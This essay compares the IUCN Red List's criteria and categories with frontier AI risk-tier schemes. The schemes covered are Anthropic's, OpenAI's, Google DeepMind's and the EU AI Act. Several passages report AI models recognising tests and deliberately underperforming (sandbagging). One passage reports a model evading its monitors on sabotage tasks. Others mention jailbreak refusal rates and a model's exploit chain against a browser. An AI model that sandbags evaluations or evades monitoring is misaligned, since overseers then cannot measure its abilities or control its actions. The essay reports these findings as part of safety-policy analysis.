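# Lessons from the IUCN Red List for AI risk tiers

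## The Red List and the main AI tier schemes

The IUCN Red List of Threatened Species is a worldwide catalogue of how close species are to extinction. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) runs the list and is a membership body of governments and conservation organisations. Assessors compare what biologists know about a species with published criteria and propose a category such as Least Concern or Critically Endangered. Governments, donors, conservation groups and companies use the categories when deciding where to put money and effort.

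AI developers and lawmakers have more recently begun to rank AI models in a similar way. Their schemes mostly concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The worry is that such a model might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or itself run a large cyberattack with little human direction. A tier is any ranked class in a risk scheme, and a model that reaches a higher tier needs stronger safeguards before its developer releases it and, under some schemes, before its developer continues building it.

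IUCN has used numerical criteria since 1994, while Anthropic published the first version of its scheme in September 2023. Three decades is long enough to show which parts of a tier scheme keep working and which cause trouble, so designers of AI schemes can learn from the Red List. No published study seems to compare the Red List directly with AI tier schemes, so anyone who wants lessons for AI has to infer them from how each system works.

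### The Red List

IUCN began listing species by extinction risk in the early 1960s. The lists grew into the Red Data Books, which by the 1980s held exhaustive accounts of the species they listed, and IUCN first used the name "Red List" in 1986. The categories were less precise than the accounts. To call a species Endangered, a compiler had to judge that it was in danger of extinction and unlikely to survive if the causes of its decline continued. The definition didn't specify how much danger or over how many years, so two competent people could reasonably interpret it differently.

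During the 1980s, IUCN's own network of volunteer experts, the Species Survival Commission, came to want a more objective and consistent way of assigning categories, according to *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026). Most of the paper's writers belong to the commission, which matters more for their verdicts on the system than for the dates they give. In 1987 the commission's steering committee asked the biologist Georgina Mace to lead the work. She and the population biologist Russell Lande published the initial proposal, *Assessing extinction threats*, in 1991. They argued that the existing definitions were largely subjective, so different authorities reached different listings. They proposed defining each category of threat by a probability of extinction within a stated period.

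Hundreds of commission members then reviewed and tested the idea, and the drafts changed considerably before the IUCN Council adopted the new system in 1994. Assessors applied it that year to every bird species, then to all mammals then known, and later to a world list of threatened trees. At IUCN's World Conservation Congress in 1996, participants questioned whether the criteria worked for commercially harvested marine species, including fish. IUCN reviewed the criteria again, adopted a modified version in 2000 and published it in 2001. That version is still in force, though IUCN has updated the accompanying guidelines sixteen times.

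The nine categories, in order of rising risk after the two that express no level of risk, are:

1. Not Evaluated
2. Data Deficient
3. Least Concern
4. Near Threatened
5. Vulnerable
6. Endangered
7. Critically Endangered
8. Extinct in the Wild
9. Extinct

A species is Not Evaluated if nobody has yet applied the criteria to it, and Data Deficient if somebody has tried but the available information does not allow any inference about its extinction risk. "Threatened" covers only Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. A species enters one of those three categories when a measured quantity, such as its population size, range or rate of decline, passes a numerical threshold. Near Threatened is for species that come close to qualifying.

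Thousands of people do this work. Many of the assessors belong to the commission's specialist groups, each of which covers a set of related species, such as antelopes, molluscs, or whales and dolphins. Partner organisations assess other large groups, as BirdLife International does for birds and Botanic Gardens Conservation International (BGCI) does for trees. At least one reviewer who did not take part in the assessment then checks how the assessor used the data and the criteria. Red List Authorities, which are bodies within the commission, organise most of this review. IUCN's own Red List Unit makes the final checks and publishes the result and the reasoning behind it.

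In October 2025 the Red List covered 172,620 species, of which 48,646 were threatened, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). IUCN's 3 December 2026 update raised those totals to 180,090 and 50,633, according to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026). The update included the first worldwide assessment of freshwater mussels and snails, which covered 5,586 species, 44 per cent of them threatened. It also added more than 1,300 tree assessments, taking the number of tree species on the list past 50,000, according to BGCI's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026).

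The number of threatened species rose by 1,987 in fourteen months, while the list grew by 7,470 species. About 28 per cent of assessed species were threatened at both dates, so the additions alone would account for a rise of roughly this size. The higher count is therefore not evidence that extinction risk in general went up. The 28 per cent figure also cannot be applied to all life on Earth, because some groups are assessed far more than others. Plants make up about 45 per cent of assessed species and vertebrates about 38 per cent, while Akçakaya and colleagues note that assessors have reached only a tiny fraction of arthropods and fungi.

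### Tier schemes for AI

Most of the AI schemes are based on a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The developer tests a model, decides whether it has reached the threshold and, if so, applies the corresponding safeguards. The companies differ in which abilities they monitor, how many levels they define and how binding the levels are.

**Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.** Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its original policy around AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level is a package of safeguards. When a model reaches a capability threshold, such as one for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic has to move up to the next package, such as the ASL-3 standards for securing and deploying a model.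 Other thresholds concern AI research, where in March 2025 Anthropic separated the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher from the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, of February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. That version added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. Capability thresholds remain, and version 3.3, in force from 26 May 2026, revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. But the unit of assessment has widened from the single model to the company's whole range of models. The Red List has no close parallel to this, because it gives each species its own entry.

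**OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.** The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts capabilities into two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical one presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model at High removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model at Critical can, among other things, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

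OpenAI used to have four risk levels, but it removed Low and Medium. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that these two levels had little practical effect, since every decent model was by then at least Medium and everyone accepted the release of Medium models. It still describes their removal as a loss, because they gave people a scale for comparing models far below the limit. IUCN, by contrast, publishes entries for species of Least Concern as well as for those close to extinction, so readers can see when a species is approaching the threatened tiers.

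OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, making it the first model OpenAI had placed in the top tier. Two days later OpenAI released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The 2025 document had not specified any safeguards for Critical, and it committed OpenAI to halting further development until it had specified them. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

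**Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.** Google DeepMind introduced its framework in May 2024 and published a third version in September 2025. Its tiers are Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Most concern misuse through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or the harmful manipulation of people's beliefs. Others concern a model's ability to speed up AI research, and a more exploratory group concerns models that might work against human control. The company runs "early warning" evaluations, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company considers better security to prevent theft of the model and limits on what users can get it to do. Before an external launch, it also reviews a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably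 safe in a stated setting.

**The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice.** European lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024. It contains two rankings, and the better-known one sorts uses of AI. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and places heavy obligations on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Some systems, such as chatbots, only have to be identified as AI, and most other uses face no new duties. A recruitment tool can be high-risk even if its underlying model is weak. The second ranking, which is closer to the companies' schemes, covers general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks, and places some of them in a class "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A provider can contest this classification, and the European Commission can add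 models that fall below the threshold.

The class with systemic risk is a single broad tier. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance, requires each company that signs to define its own finer tiers of systemic risk, and provides no common ones. The tiers must be measurable and refer to model capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has already reached. OpenAI responded with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to the European code and to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three areas that OpenAI tracks under the older framework.

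### Differences that limit the comparison

The most obvious difference is the number of cases. The Red List covers 180,090 species, while AI companies have put perhaps a few dozen frontier models through their schemes. With so many species, IUCN can see how its criteria work in practice. If a rule gives absurd results for some group of fish, the problem appears across many species, and people who know those fish will object, as they did in 1996. A badly drawn AI threshold may show up only once, in a model that a company is waiting to release. Red List statistics on how often assessors agree, or on the share of cases in each tier, therefore have no real AI counterpart yet. Lessons about how to word a rule or document a decision depend much less on having many cases, so they will probably apply better to AI.

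Researchers can also check IUCN's tiers against extinctions by asking whether species in the higher categories died out more often. AI developers have much less evidence for checking theirs. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it acknowledges that its safeguards may have to address harms that have never occurred. A developer can test whether a model has a given capability, but nobody can tell from the record whether that capability leads to catastrophe as often as the tier implies.

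AI developers write the criteria, test their own products against them and bear the commercial cost of a high rating. Red List assessors are not neutral about nature, and some have spent their careers on the species they assess, but they are not rating a product they make and sell. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. In February 2026, Anthropic itself determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming hard and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mace and Lande made much the same complaint about subjectivity in the Red Data Books.

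This contrast has softened during 2026. Since April, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request outside review of the Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. That is a substantial change, but it still falls short of the Red List's arrangement, in which an independent reviewer examines each species' proposed category under criteria that the assessor did not write. The criteria also differ between AI companies. The Red List uses "Endangered" to mean the same thing for an orchid and an antelope, but OpenAI's High and a Critical Capability Level at Google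 DeepMind are different standards, so a model's place in one scheme does not determine its place in the other.

Risk ratings also change much faster in AI than on the Red List. The December 2026 update moved the sei whale from Endangered to Vulnerable and the Arabian oryx from Vulnerable to Near Threatened. The whale has had international protection in the North Pacific since 1975, and its numbers have probably tripled since then, from around 15,000 mature animals to around 45,000 (Nitnaware, 2026, *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*). They may still be 50 to 70 per cent below the 1956 level. The species took half a century of recovery to reach Vulnerable. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, and it had a model at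 Critical less than seventeen months later.

IUCN regards a Red List assessment as out of date after ten years. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six in 2024, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Much of the Red List's value comes from following the same species over a long time. AI schemes will get less of that value because a developer has usually replaced a model by the time of the next assessment. A flawed AI threshold can also fail within a year of publication, which leaves little time for the kind of testing that IUCN carried out between 1991 and 1994.

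Finally, a model may respond to being tested. Species can be very hard to observe, and estimates of sei whale numbers are rough because the whales prefer deep water far from shore. But the whales do not behave differently because they are being assessed for the Red List. A language model can sometimes recognise a test, and it could in principle do worse on it than in real use. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it among the capabilities that need more research. It proposes either finding test methods that overcome sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. IUCN's methods for handling poor data were not designed for a subject that might be withholding information, so an AI scheme needs other guidance on this point.

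## Deciding what a tier measures and what it triggers

Designers of a tier scheme have to decide what a tier means before they can write thresholds for it. A tier can represent a risk (how likely some bad outcome is), a priority (how early a case should get money or attention), or a required response, such as a ban on hunting or a delay to a product. People easily confuse these because they mostly want to know the risk in order to decide what to do. But spending the next million dollars on a species very close to extinction can be a poor use of the money, and a model with a dangerous ability can still be fairly safe to release.

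IUCN chose risk. A Red List category estimates a species' extinction risk under present circumstances, and no action follows from it automatically. Governments draw on the categories when they decide which species to protect by law or to propose for trade restrictions, but they write those rules themselves. (Listing under the US Endangered Species Act, by contrast, itself brings legal protection.)

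### Risk and priority

In 2002 the ecologist Hugh Possingham and colleagues published a much-cited criticism, *Limits to the use of threatened species lists*. They accepted that such lists can estimate extinction risk well, but objected that governments and conservation bodies also used them for purposes they weren't designed for, including sharing out recovery money, designing nature reserves, restricting development and reporting on the state of the environment. They argued that it is inefficient to spend the most on the species in the highest tier, because a threat category doesn't show what help costs or how likely it is to work. Some of those species need very expensive help that will probably fail, while the same sum might secure several less threatened ones.

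A Red List category contains information about urgency, but a good funding decision also needs the costs and the odds of success. Suppose that 10 million dollars would raise a Critically Endangered bird's chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent, an expected gain of 0.1 species. Suppose the same money could instead raise the chance of survival of each of ten Vulnerable plants from 90 to 95 per cent, an expected gain of ten times 0.05, or 0.5 species. A fund that worked down the list from the top would choose the bird, although the expected gain from the plants is five times as large. That choice is still defensible, since the plants will probably be around in ten years and the bird may not.

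Akçakaya and colleagues answer criticism of this kind by pointing out that IUCN never intended the Red List to be the sole means of setting priorities, including funding decisions. IUCN wrote in the 2001 criteria that a system of priorities would also have to include factors such as costs, logistics and chances of success. Possingham's group agreed that risk and priority are different quantities, and the ecologist David Keith was an author on both papers. The remaining dispute is over how the list is used. Large donors such as the Global Environment Facility rely on Red List data when they allocate money, and if some of them rely too heavily on the categories, a better definition of Endangered would not fix that. Keeping cost out of the category does at least help careful donors, who can add their own estimate of cost without first having to work out how much of it IUCN had already included.

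### Low risk and recovery

On the Red List, Least Concern means that a species is unlikely to go extinct soon. It does not mean, as many readers expect, that the species has recovered or that conservationists have no reason to worry about it. Assessors normally measure a population's decline over three generations, so earlier losses do not count. For example, hunters might have cleared a deer species from most of its range in the nineteenth century. If its generation length is six years and the surviving herds are large and have held steady for the past eighteen years, the species will probably be Least Concern.

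IUCN now measures the missing part separately, in the Green Status of Species. Assessors divide a species' range, including the parts it has lost, into areas. They record how the species is doing in each area and use this to estimate how far it is from full recovery. The deer would have a Green Status of Depleted. Assessors also measure how much past conservation has helped a species and how much it depends on ongoing conservation. After extensive testing, IUCN is making Green Status part of the Red List process.

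The 1994 Red List system had a class called Conservation Dependent. IUCN dropped it in 2001, but its guidelines still let assessors put a species in Near Threatened because it relied on conservation, even if its extinction risk was lower than that tier implied. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a Near Threatened species was close to the threatened tiers or doing well under protection. IUCN ended the practice in 2022, on the grounds that species in any tier can depend on conservation and that the tier should reflect extinction risk alone.

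The cleaner definition has a drawback. Some conservationists fear that when a species moves to a lower-risk category, donors and governments will take it as a reason to stop the work that led to the improvement. Akçakaya and colleagues acknowledge these controversies and point to the Green Status for information on how much a species depends on conservation. That addresses the concern only if the people who decide on funding read both ratings.

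### Capability, residual risk and permitted use

Safeguards can make a model less dangerous without making it less capable, so an AI developer has to distinguish at least three things. Capability is what the model can do. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Permitted use is who may use the model, and for what.

A Red List category is closer to residual risk than to capability, because it takes existing conservation as given. A rhinoceros population that survives thanks to armed patrols gets the category that fits its risk with the patrols in place. OpenAI's High and Critical tiers instead describe a model before any safeguards. OpenAI measures capability by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, which approximates what a determined attacker could get out of it. The conservation equivalent would be to assess the rhinoceroses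 as if they had no patrols. A developer that published only residual risk would risk the same problem IUCN has had with improving species, since a low rating could look like a reason to remove the safeguards that produced it.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and then recommends whether to release the model. Residual risk is specific to each release, so OpenAI must reassess it before letting customers retrain an existing model or publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. But OpenAI has named tiers only for capability. For residual risk, it asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no figure for what is sufficient.

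Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) requires each Risk Report to analyse the leftover risk for each threat and for the company's models overall, and then to explain separately whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models make its own contribution look small. Anthropic can therefore report that the risk is high and still approve the model, but readers will be able to see that it did so.

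GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at Critical in cybersecurity, is a real case in which the three ratings differ. In tests led by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI still judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. When testers used tricks known as jailbreaks to ask for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences, such as software that screens conversations, would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI planned a general release but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with more defenders to follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

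| Basis of the rating | Result for Astra, September 2026 | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability in cybersecurity | Critical, the top tier | New evidence about what the model can do |
| Residual risk | Low enough for release, in OpenAI's judgement | A new way round the safeguards, or wider access |
| Permitted use | General release, with advanced cybersecurity work for a few testers | A decision to admit more users |

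These ratings are linked because limiting access is a safeguard. If OpenAI opened the advanced functions to everyone, the residual risk would rise while the capability rating stayed at Critical. The residual risk rating is the least reliable of them. When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

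How OpenAI decided what the tier required is a further weakness. The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical, so OpenAI set out which dangers they had to cover in the same announcement that placed Astra in the tier and judged its safeguards sufficient. The safeguards may well have been sufficient, but when a developer defines the required response while a model is waiting for release, outsiders can't easily tell whether it fitted the requirement to the model.

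The EU AI Act would classify Astra in yet another way, by the job a company gave it, regardless of its skill at hacking browsers.

### The changing meaning of "AI Safety Level"

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, used one label for several of these things. An AI Safety Level (ASL) could refer to a model or to the safeguards around it, so "ASL-3" might describe what a model could do or how well Anthropic protected it. In October 2024 the company restricted the term to groups of safeguards and introduced "Capability Threshold" for the abilities that call for them. It wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad classes of model. A single level for the whole model would hide the fact that a model can be near the threshold for weapons but far from the one for automating research.

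The same revision loosened one automatic trigger. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own in the outside world would have needed stronger safeguards at once. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level first described, did not warrant the ASL-3 standard, and made the threshold a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each next level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

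Since February 2026 Anthropic has used the term "ASL" only for the protections it maintains on existing models. For future abilities, it found lists of controls "overly rigid" and now asks what argument for safety a developer should be able to make, an approach closer to safety cases. Each change made the term more exact, but "ASL-3" does not mean quite the same thing in a 2023 document as in one from 2026. IUCN had a similar problem with its Near Threatened category and fixed it differently, by keeping the older risk meaning and moving conservation dependence to another measure.

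The old arrangement had another problem besides vagueness. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund write that part of Anthropic's case for the February rewrite was that the old policy had created a perverse incentive. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. This seems the best argument for the Red List's approach, since raters have less temptation to shade a rating that has no consequences for them.

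AI developers cannot copy the approach completely, though. Anthropic counts forcing the company to do difficult safety work among the past successes of its policy's requirements, and a threshold without consequences would lose that effect. IUCN can leave the consequences to governments, donors and courts, but AI so far has many fewer bodies ready to act. A workable compromise would be to keep a published response for each tier but have different people decide the tier and the response, preferably with someone outside the company deciding the tier.

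### When a rival is less careful

What a tier triggers can also depend on what other developers do. The Red List doesn't have this problem, because one orchid's category doesn't depend on how people treat a different orchid. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is titled after the standard model of the problem, in which all the companies might be better off if they all slowed down, but each fears losing ground if it slows alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for this situation, with opposite starting points.

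OpenAI starts from its full requirements but may reduce them in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with evidence that they are.

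The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but still obstruct legitimate users. The clause also changes only the response, so a Critical model is still classified as Critical. One objection is that OpenAI itself would judge whether its adjustment was justified, and being "more protective than the other developer" requires very little if that developer has almost no protection. Another is that adjustments by several companies could together raise the risk a good deal, even if each hardly matters by itself. If every company followed this rule, none could use it to become less protective than the least careful one, because each has to stay more protective than the rival it cites. But a single developer with no safeguards would be enough to let the rest weaken theirs substantially.

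Anthropic used to have a clause of the same type. Williams and Freund trace it to the 2023 policy, which allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was near. The second version widened this to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 rewrite reversed the starting point, so Anthropic now promises a modest set of protections whatever others do and commits to more only under certain conditions.

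Two of these conditional commitments can delay a model. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will at least match their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's significantly better safeguard if it could put that safeguard in place at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

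Neither commitment to delay covers the situation that prompted the rewrite, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic deliberately left this out because it believes that if a careful company stopped in that situation, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. A model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress must have roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A model that crossed only the threshold for novel biological weapons would not trigger either commitment. Anthropic plans safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for that model. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, which would probably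 require security good enough to resist well-resourced attackers.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They worry that without the old commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, which will pay less attention to a report admitting high risk if the company proceeds anyway. They came round to the change because they thought it was more honest. They doubted that Anthropic would really have paused, and thought an escape clause would have tempted it to argue that each increase in risk was small. They also liked the promise to match better safeguards, because it could lead companies to compete to improve them. Anthropic's chief executive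 believes this kind of competition already happens. Relying on his own experience of hiring, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those employers then become much more interested in it.

Verification is the weak point of both companies' rules. OpenAI has to confirm what safeguards a rival lacks, and Anthropic has to know how strong every rival's safeguards are and what each will build next. Anthropic admits it will often not have enough information, and thinks outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers would be best placed to apply its recommendations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for government intervention alongside collective action by the companies.

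Companies can also hold back releases when no clause requires it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and still regards a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. The pause is some evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a binding promise. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, so rivals deciding whether to follow have less to rely on than they would with a published commitment.

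## Writing criteria and thresholds

Once designers have defined a tier, they need rules for assigning cases to it. IUCN uses five criteria, labelled A to E. Each takes a quantity that biologists can measure or estimate and sets a threshold on it for each of the three threatened tiers. The thresholds have not changed since 2001.

### The five Red List criteria

| Criterion | Quantity | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
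|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Past reduction in population over 10 years or 3 generations, with causes that have stopped and that people understand and can reverse | at least 50% | at least 70% | at least 90% |
| A2, A3, A4 | Other reductions over the same period: past (A2), future (A3) or spanning both (A4) | at least 30% | at least 50% | at least 80% |
| B1 | Extent of occurrence | under 20,000 km² | under 5,000 km² | under 100 km² |
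| B2 | Area of occupancy | under 2,000 km² | under 500 km² | under 10 km² |
| B1 and B2 also need two of these | (a) severe fragmentation or few locations; (b) continuing decline; (c) extreme fluctuations | at most 10 locations | at most 5 locations | 1 location |
| C | Mature individuals, with either C1 or C2 | under 10,000 | under 2,500 | under 250 |
| C1 | Continuing decline at a minimum rate | 10% in 10 years or 3 generations | 20% in 5 years or 2 generations | 25% in 3 years or 1 generation |
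| C2 | Any continuing decline, plus extreme fluctuations, or no subpopulation above a set size, or nearly all individuals in one subpopulation | at most 1,000 in each, or 100% in one | at most 250 in each, or 95% in one | at most 50 in each, or 90% in one |
| D | Mature individuals, with no other condition | under 1,000 | under 250 | under 50 |
| D2 | Very small range (typically under 20 km² or at most 5 locations) and a plausible threat that could quickly ruin the species | qualifies | does not apply | does not apply |
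| E | Probability of extinction in the wild | at least 10% in 100 years | at least 20% in 20 years or 5 generations | at least 50% in 10 years or 3 generations |

Where the table gives both years and generations, assessors use whichever is longer, but they never look more than 100 years ahead.

Criterion E is closest to what the tiers mean because it is a probability of extinction, much as Mace and Lande proposed. But it needs a population model, and few species have enough data for one. Assessors therefore rely mostly on criteria A to D, which cover symptoms that tend to accompany high risk. IUCN set the thresholds through wide consultation and conceded in the 2001 criteria that it had no formal justification for them. A 50 per cent population reduction is a reasonable threshold, but nobody has shown that risk jumps between 49 and 50 per cent.

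Population size under criteria A, C and D means the number of mature individuals, those that biologists know or infer to be capable of reproducing. Seedlings, tadpoles and adults that will never breed don't count. Akçakaya and colleagues mention further adjustments for uneven sex ratios, fluctuating populations and clonal organisms. For a herd of 400 adults with only 50 females, the assessor should use a figure well below 400.

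Generation length is the average age of the parents of the current newborns. If a bird first breeds at two but the average parent of this year's chicks is five, the generation length is five years. For a heavily hunted species, assessors use the generation length from before the hunting. Hunters often remove the oldest animals, which shortens the generation and would also shorten the period over which assessors look for a decline.

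The two measures of range are easy to mix up. To find the extent of occurrence, an assessor draws the smallest polygon without inward bends around all the places where the species now lives, even if much of the land inside is unsuitable. The polygon's area indicates how widely the risk to the species is spread, since a single fire or disease is less likely to reach all of a widely scattered species. To find the area of occupancy, the assessor lays a grid of two-kilometre squares over the map and adds up the area of those that contain the species. Each square covers four square kilometres, so only a species in one or two squares has an area of occupancy small enough for Critically Endangered.

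A species' measured area of occupancy depends on the size of the squares used. An orchid that grows in 30 tiny meadows, each in a different square 2 km on a side, has an area of occupancy of 120 km², which is within the limit for Endangered. With squares 100 metres on a side, the area would be 0.3 km², far below the limit for Critically Endangered. A threshold therefore means little without a fixed method of measurement. The IUCN (2019) guidelines have about five pages on the criteria and thresholds, and about 37 on the definitions of the terms in them.

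Some of those terms still leave room for judgement. A "location" is an area in which one threatening event could rapidly affect every individual present, so the number of locations depends on which threat the assessor considers most serious. IUCN considers the criteria suitable for all living things except micro-organisms.

### A worked example and three rules

A species needs to meet only one IUCN criterion to enter a threatened tier, and if different criteria give different tiers, the highest one applies. Most time windows depend on generation length, as the table shows.

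An imaginary seabird has a generation length of 8 years. Three generations last 24 years, which is longer than the ten-year minimum, so the assessor compares today's population with that of 24 years ago. It has fallen from 12,000 mature individuals to 5,400, a loss of 55 per cent. Fishing lines are still drowning the birds, so criterion A2 applies, and the species is Endangered because the loss falls between the criterion's thresholds of 50 and 80 per cent.

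The bird qualifies as Vulnerable under criterion C1 because its population of 5,400 is between 2,500 and 10,000 and its continuing decline exceeds 10 per cent in three generations. The population is too large for criterion D, the range is too large for B, and nobody has built the model that E requires. IUCN would list the bird as Endangered under criterion A2. If the fishing had stopped and the losses were clearly reversible, the assessor would use A1 instead, and the same 55 per cent decline would make the bird only Vulnerable.

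The main benefit of the one-criterion rule is that assessors can work with whatever data exist. Akçakaya and colleagues note that nobody has good figures for the population size or trend of many fishes, invertebrates and plants. A snail that lives in a few drying springs can still qualify under criterion B from a map and evidence of decline. The rule also lets the Red List combine information on threats, biological traits and symptoms of decline, whereas other systems mainly use one of these. This helps because assessors can often tell that a species is in trouble before they know why.

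One drawback is that a single tier can hold very different cases. The Endangered tier can include both a fish with millions of adults left, listed under A2, and a shrub with 200, listed under D. Errors also accumulate upward, because an extra criterion can raise a species' tier but never lower it. If five independent tests each had a 5 per cent chance of classing a non-threatened species as threatened, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The real criteria share data, so their errors overlap and the upward bias is probably smaller than in this example.

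Using the highest tier that any criterion gives means IUCN doesn't have to weight the criteria against each other, and it keeps good results from offsetting a bad one. The passenger pigeon had an enormous population and range when its collapse began, so an average over several measures would have made it look safe for longer than a measure of decline would have. However, a single poor estimate can decide the result. The short code that IUCN publishes with each tier leaves out criteria that gave a lower one, so a reader who saw only "Endangered A2" for a seabird would not learn that it was also Vulnerable under C1.

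Because the window scales with generation length, the same annual rate of decline can put species in different categories. The seabird's decline works out at about 3.3 per cent a year. A vole population declining at that rate would lose 28 per cent over the minimum window of ten years and narrowly miss Vulnerable under criterion A. An elephant population with a generation length of 25 years would have a window of 75 years, and if it had declined at that rate throughout, it would have lost 92 per cent and be Critically Endangered.

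That difference is intentional. A species of any generation length can decline quickly, but a long-lived one recovers much more slowly. Akçakaya and colleagues reject a critic's proposal to use one fixed period for all species because it would underestimate the risk to long-lived ones. Their argument is good, but scaling the period to generation length requires more data. Few people were counting elephants 75 years ago, and biologists often have to estimate generation length with formulas designed for limited information. If the seabird's generation length were 6.5 years instead of 8, the window would be 19.5 years, the reduction would be about 48 per cent, and the bird would be classified as Vulnerable.

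### The wording of AI thresholds

Most AI developers with a published scheme use some kind of threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such developers and lists capability thresholds among the elements their policies share. Three current thresholds show how far the wording varies.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, with exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

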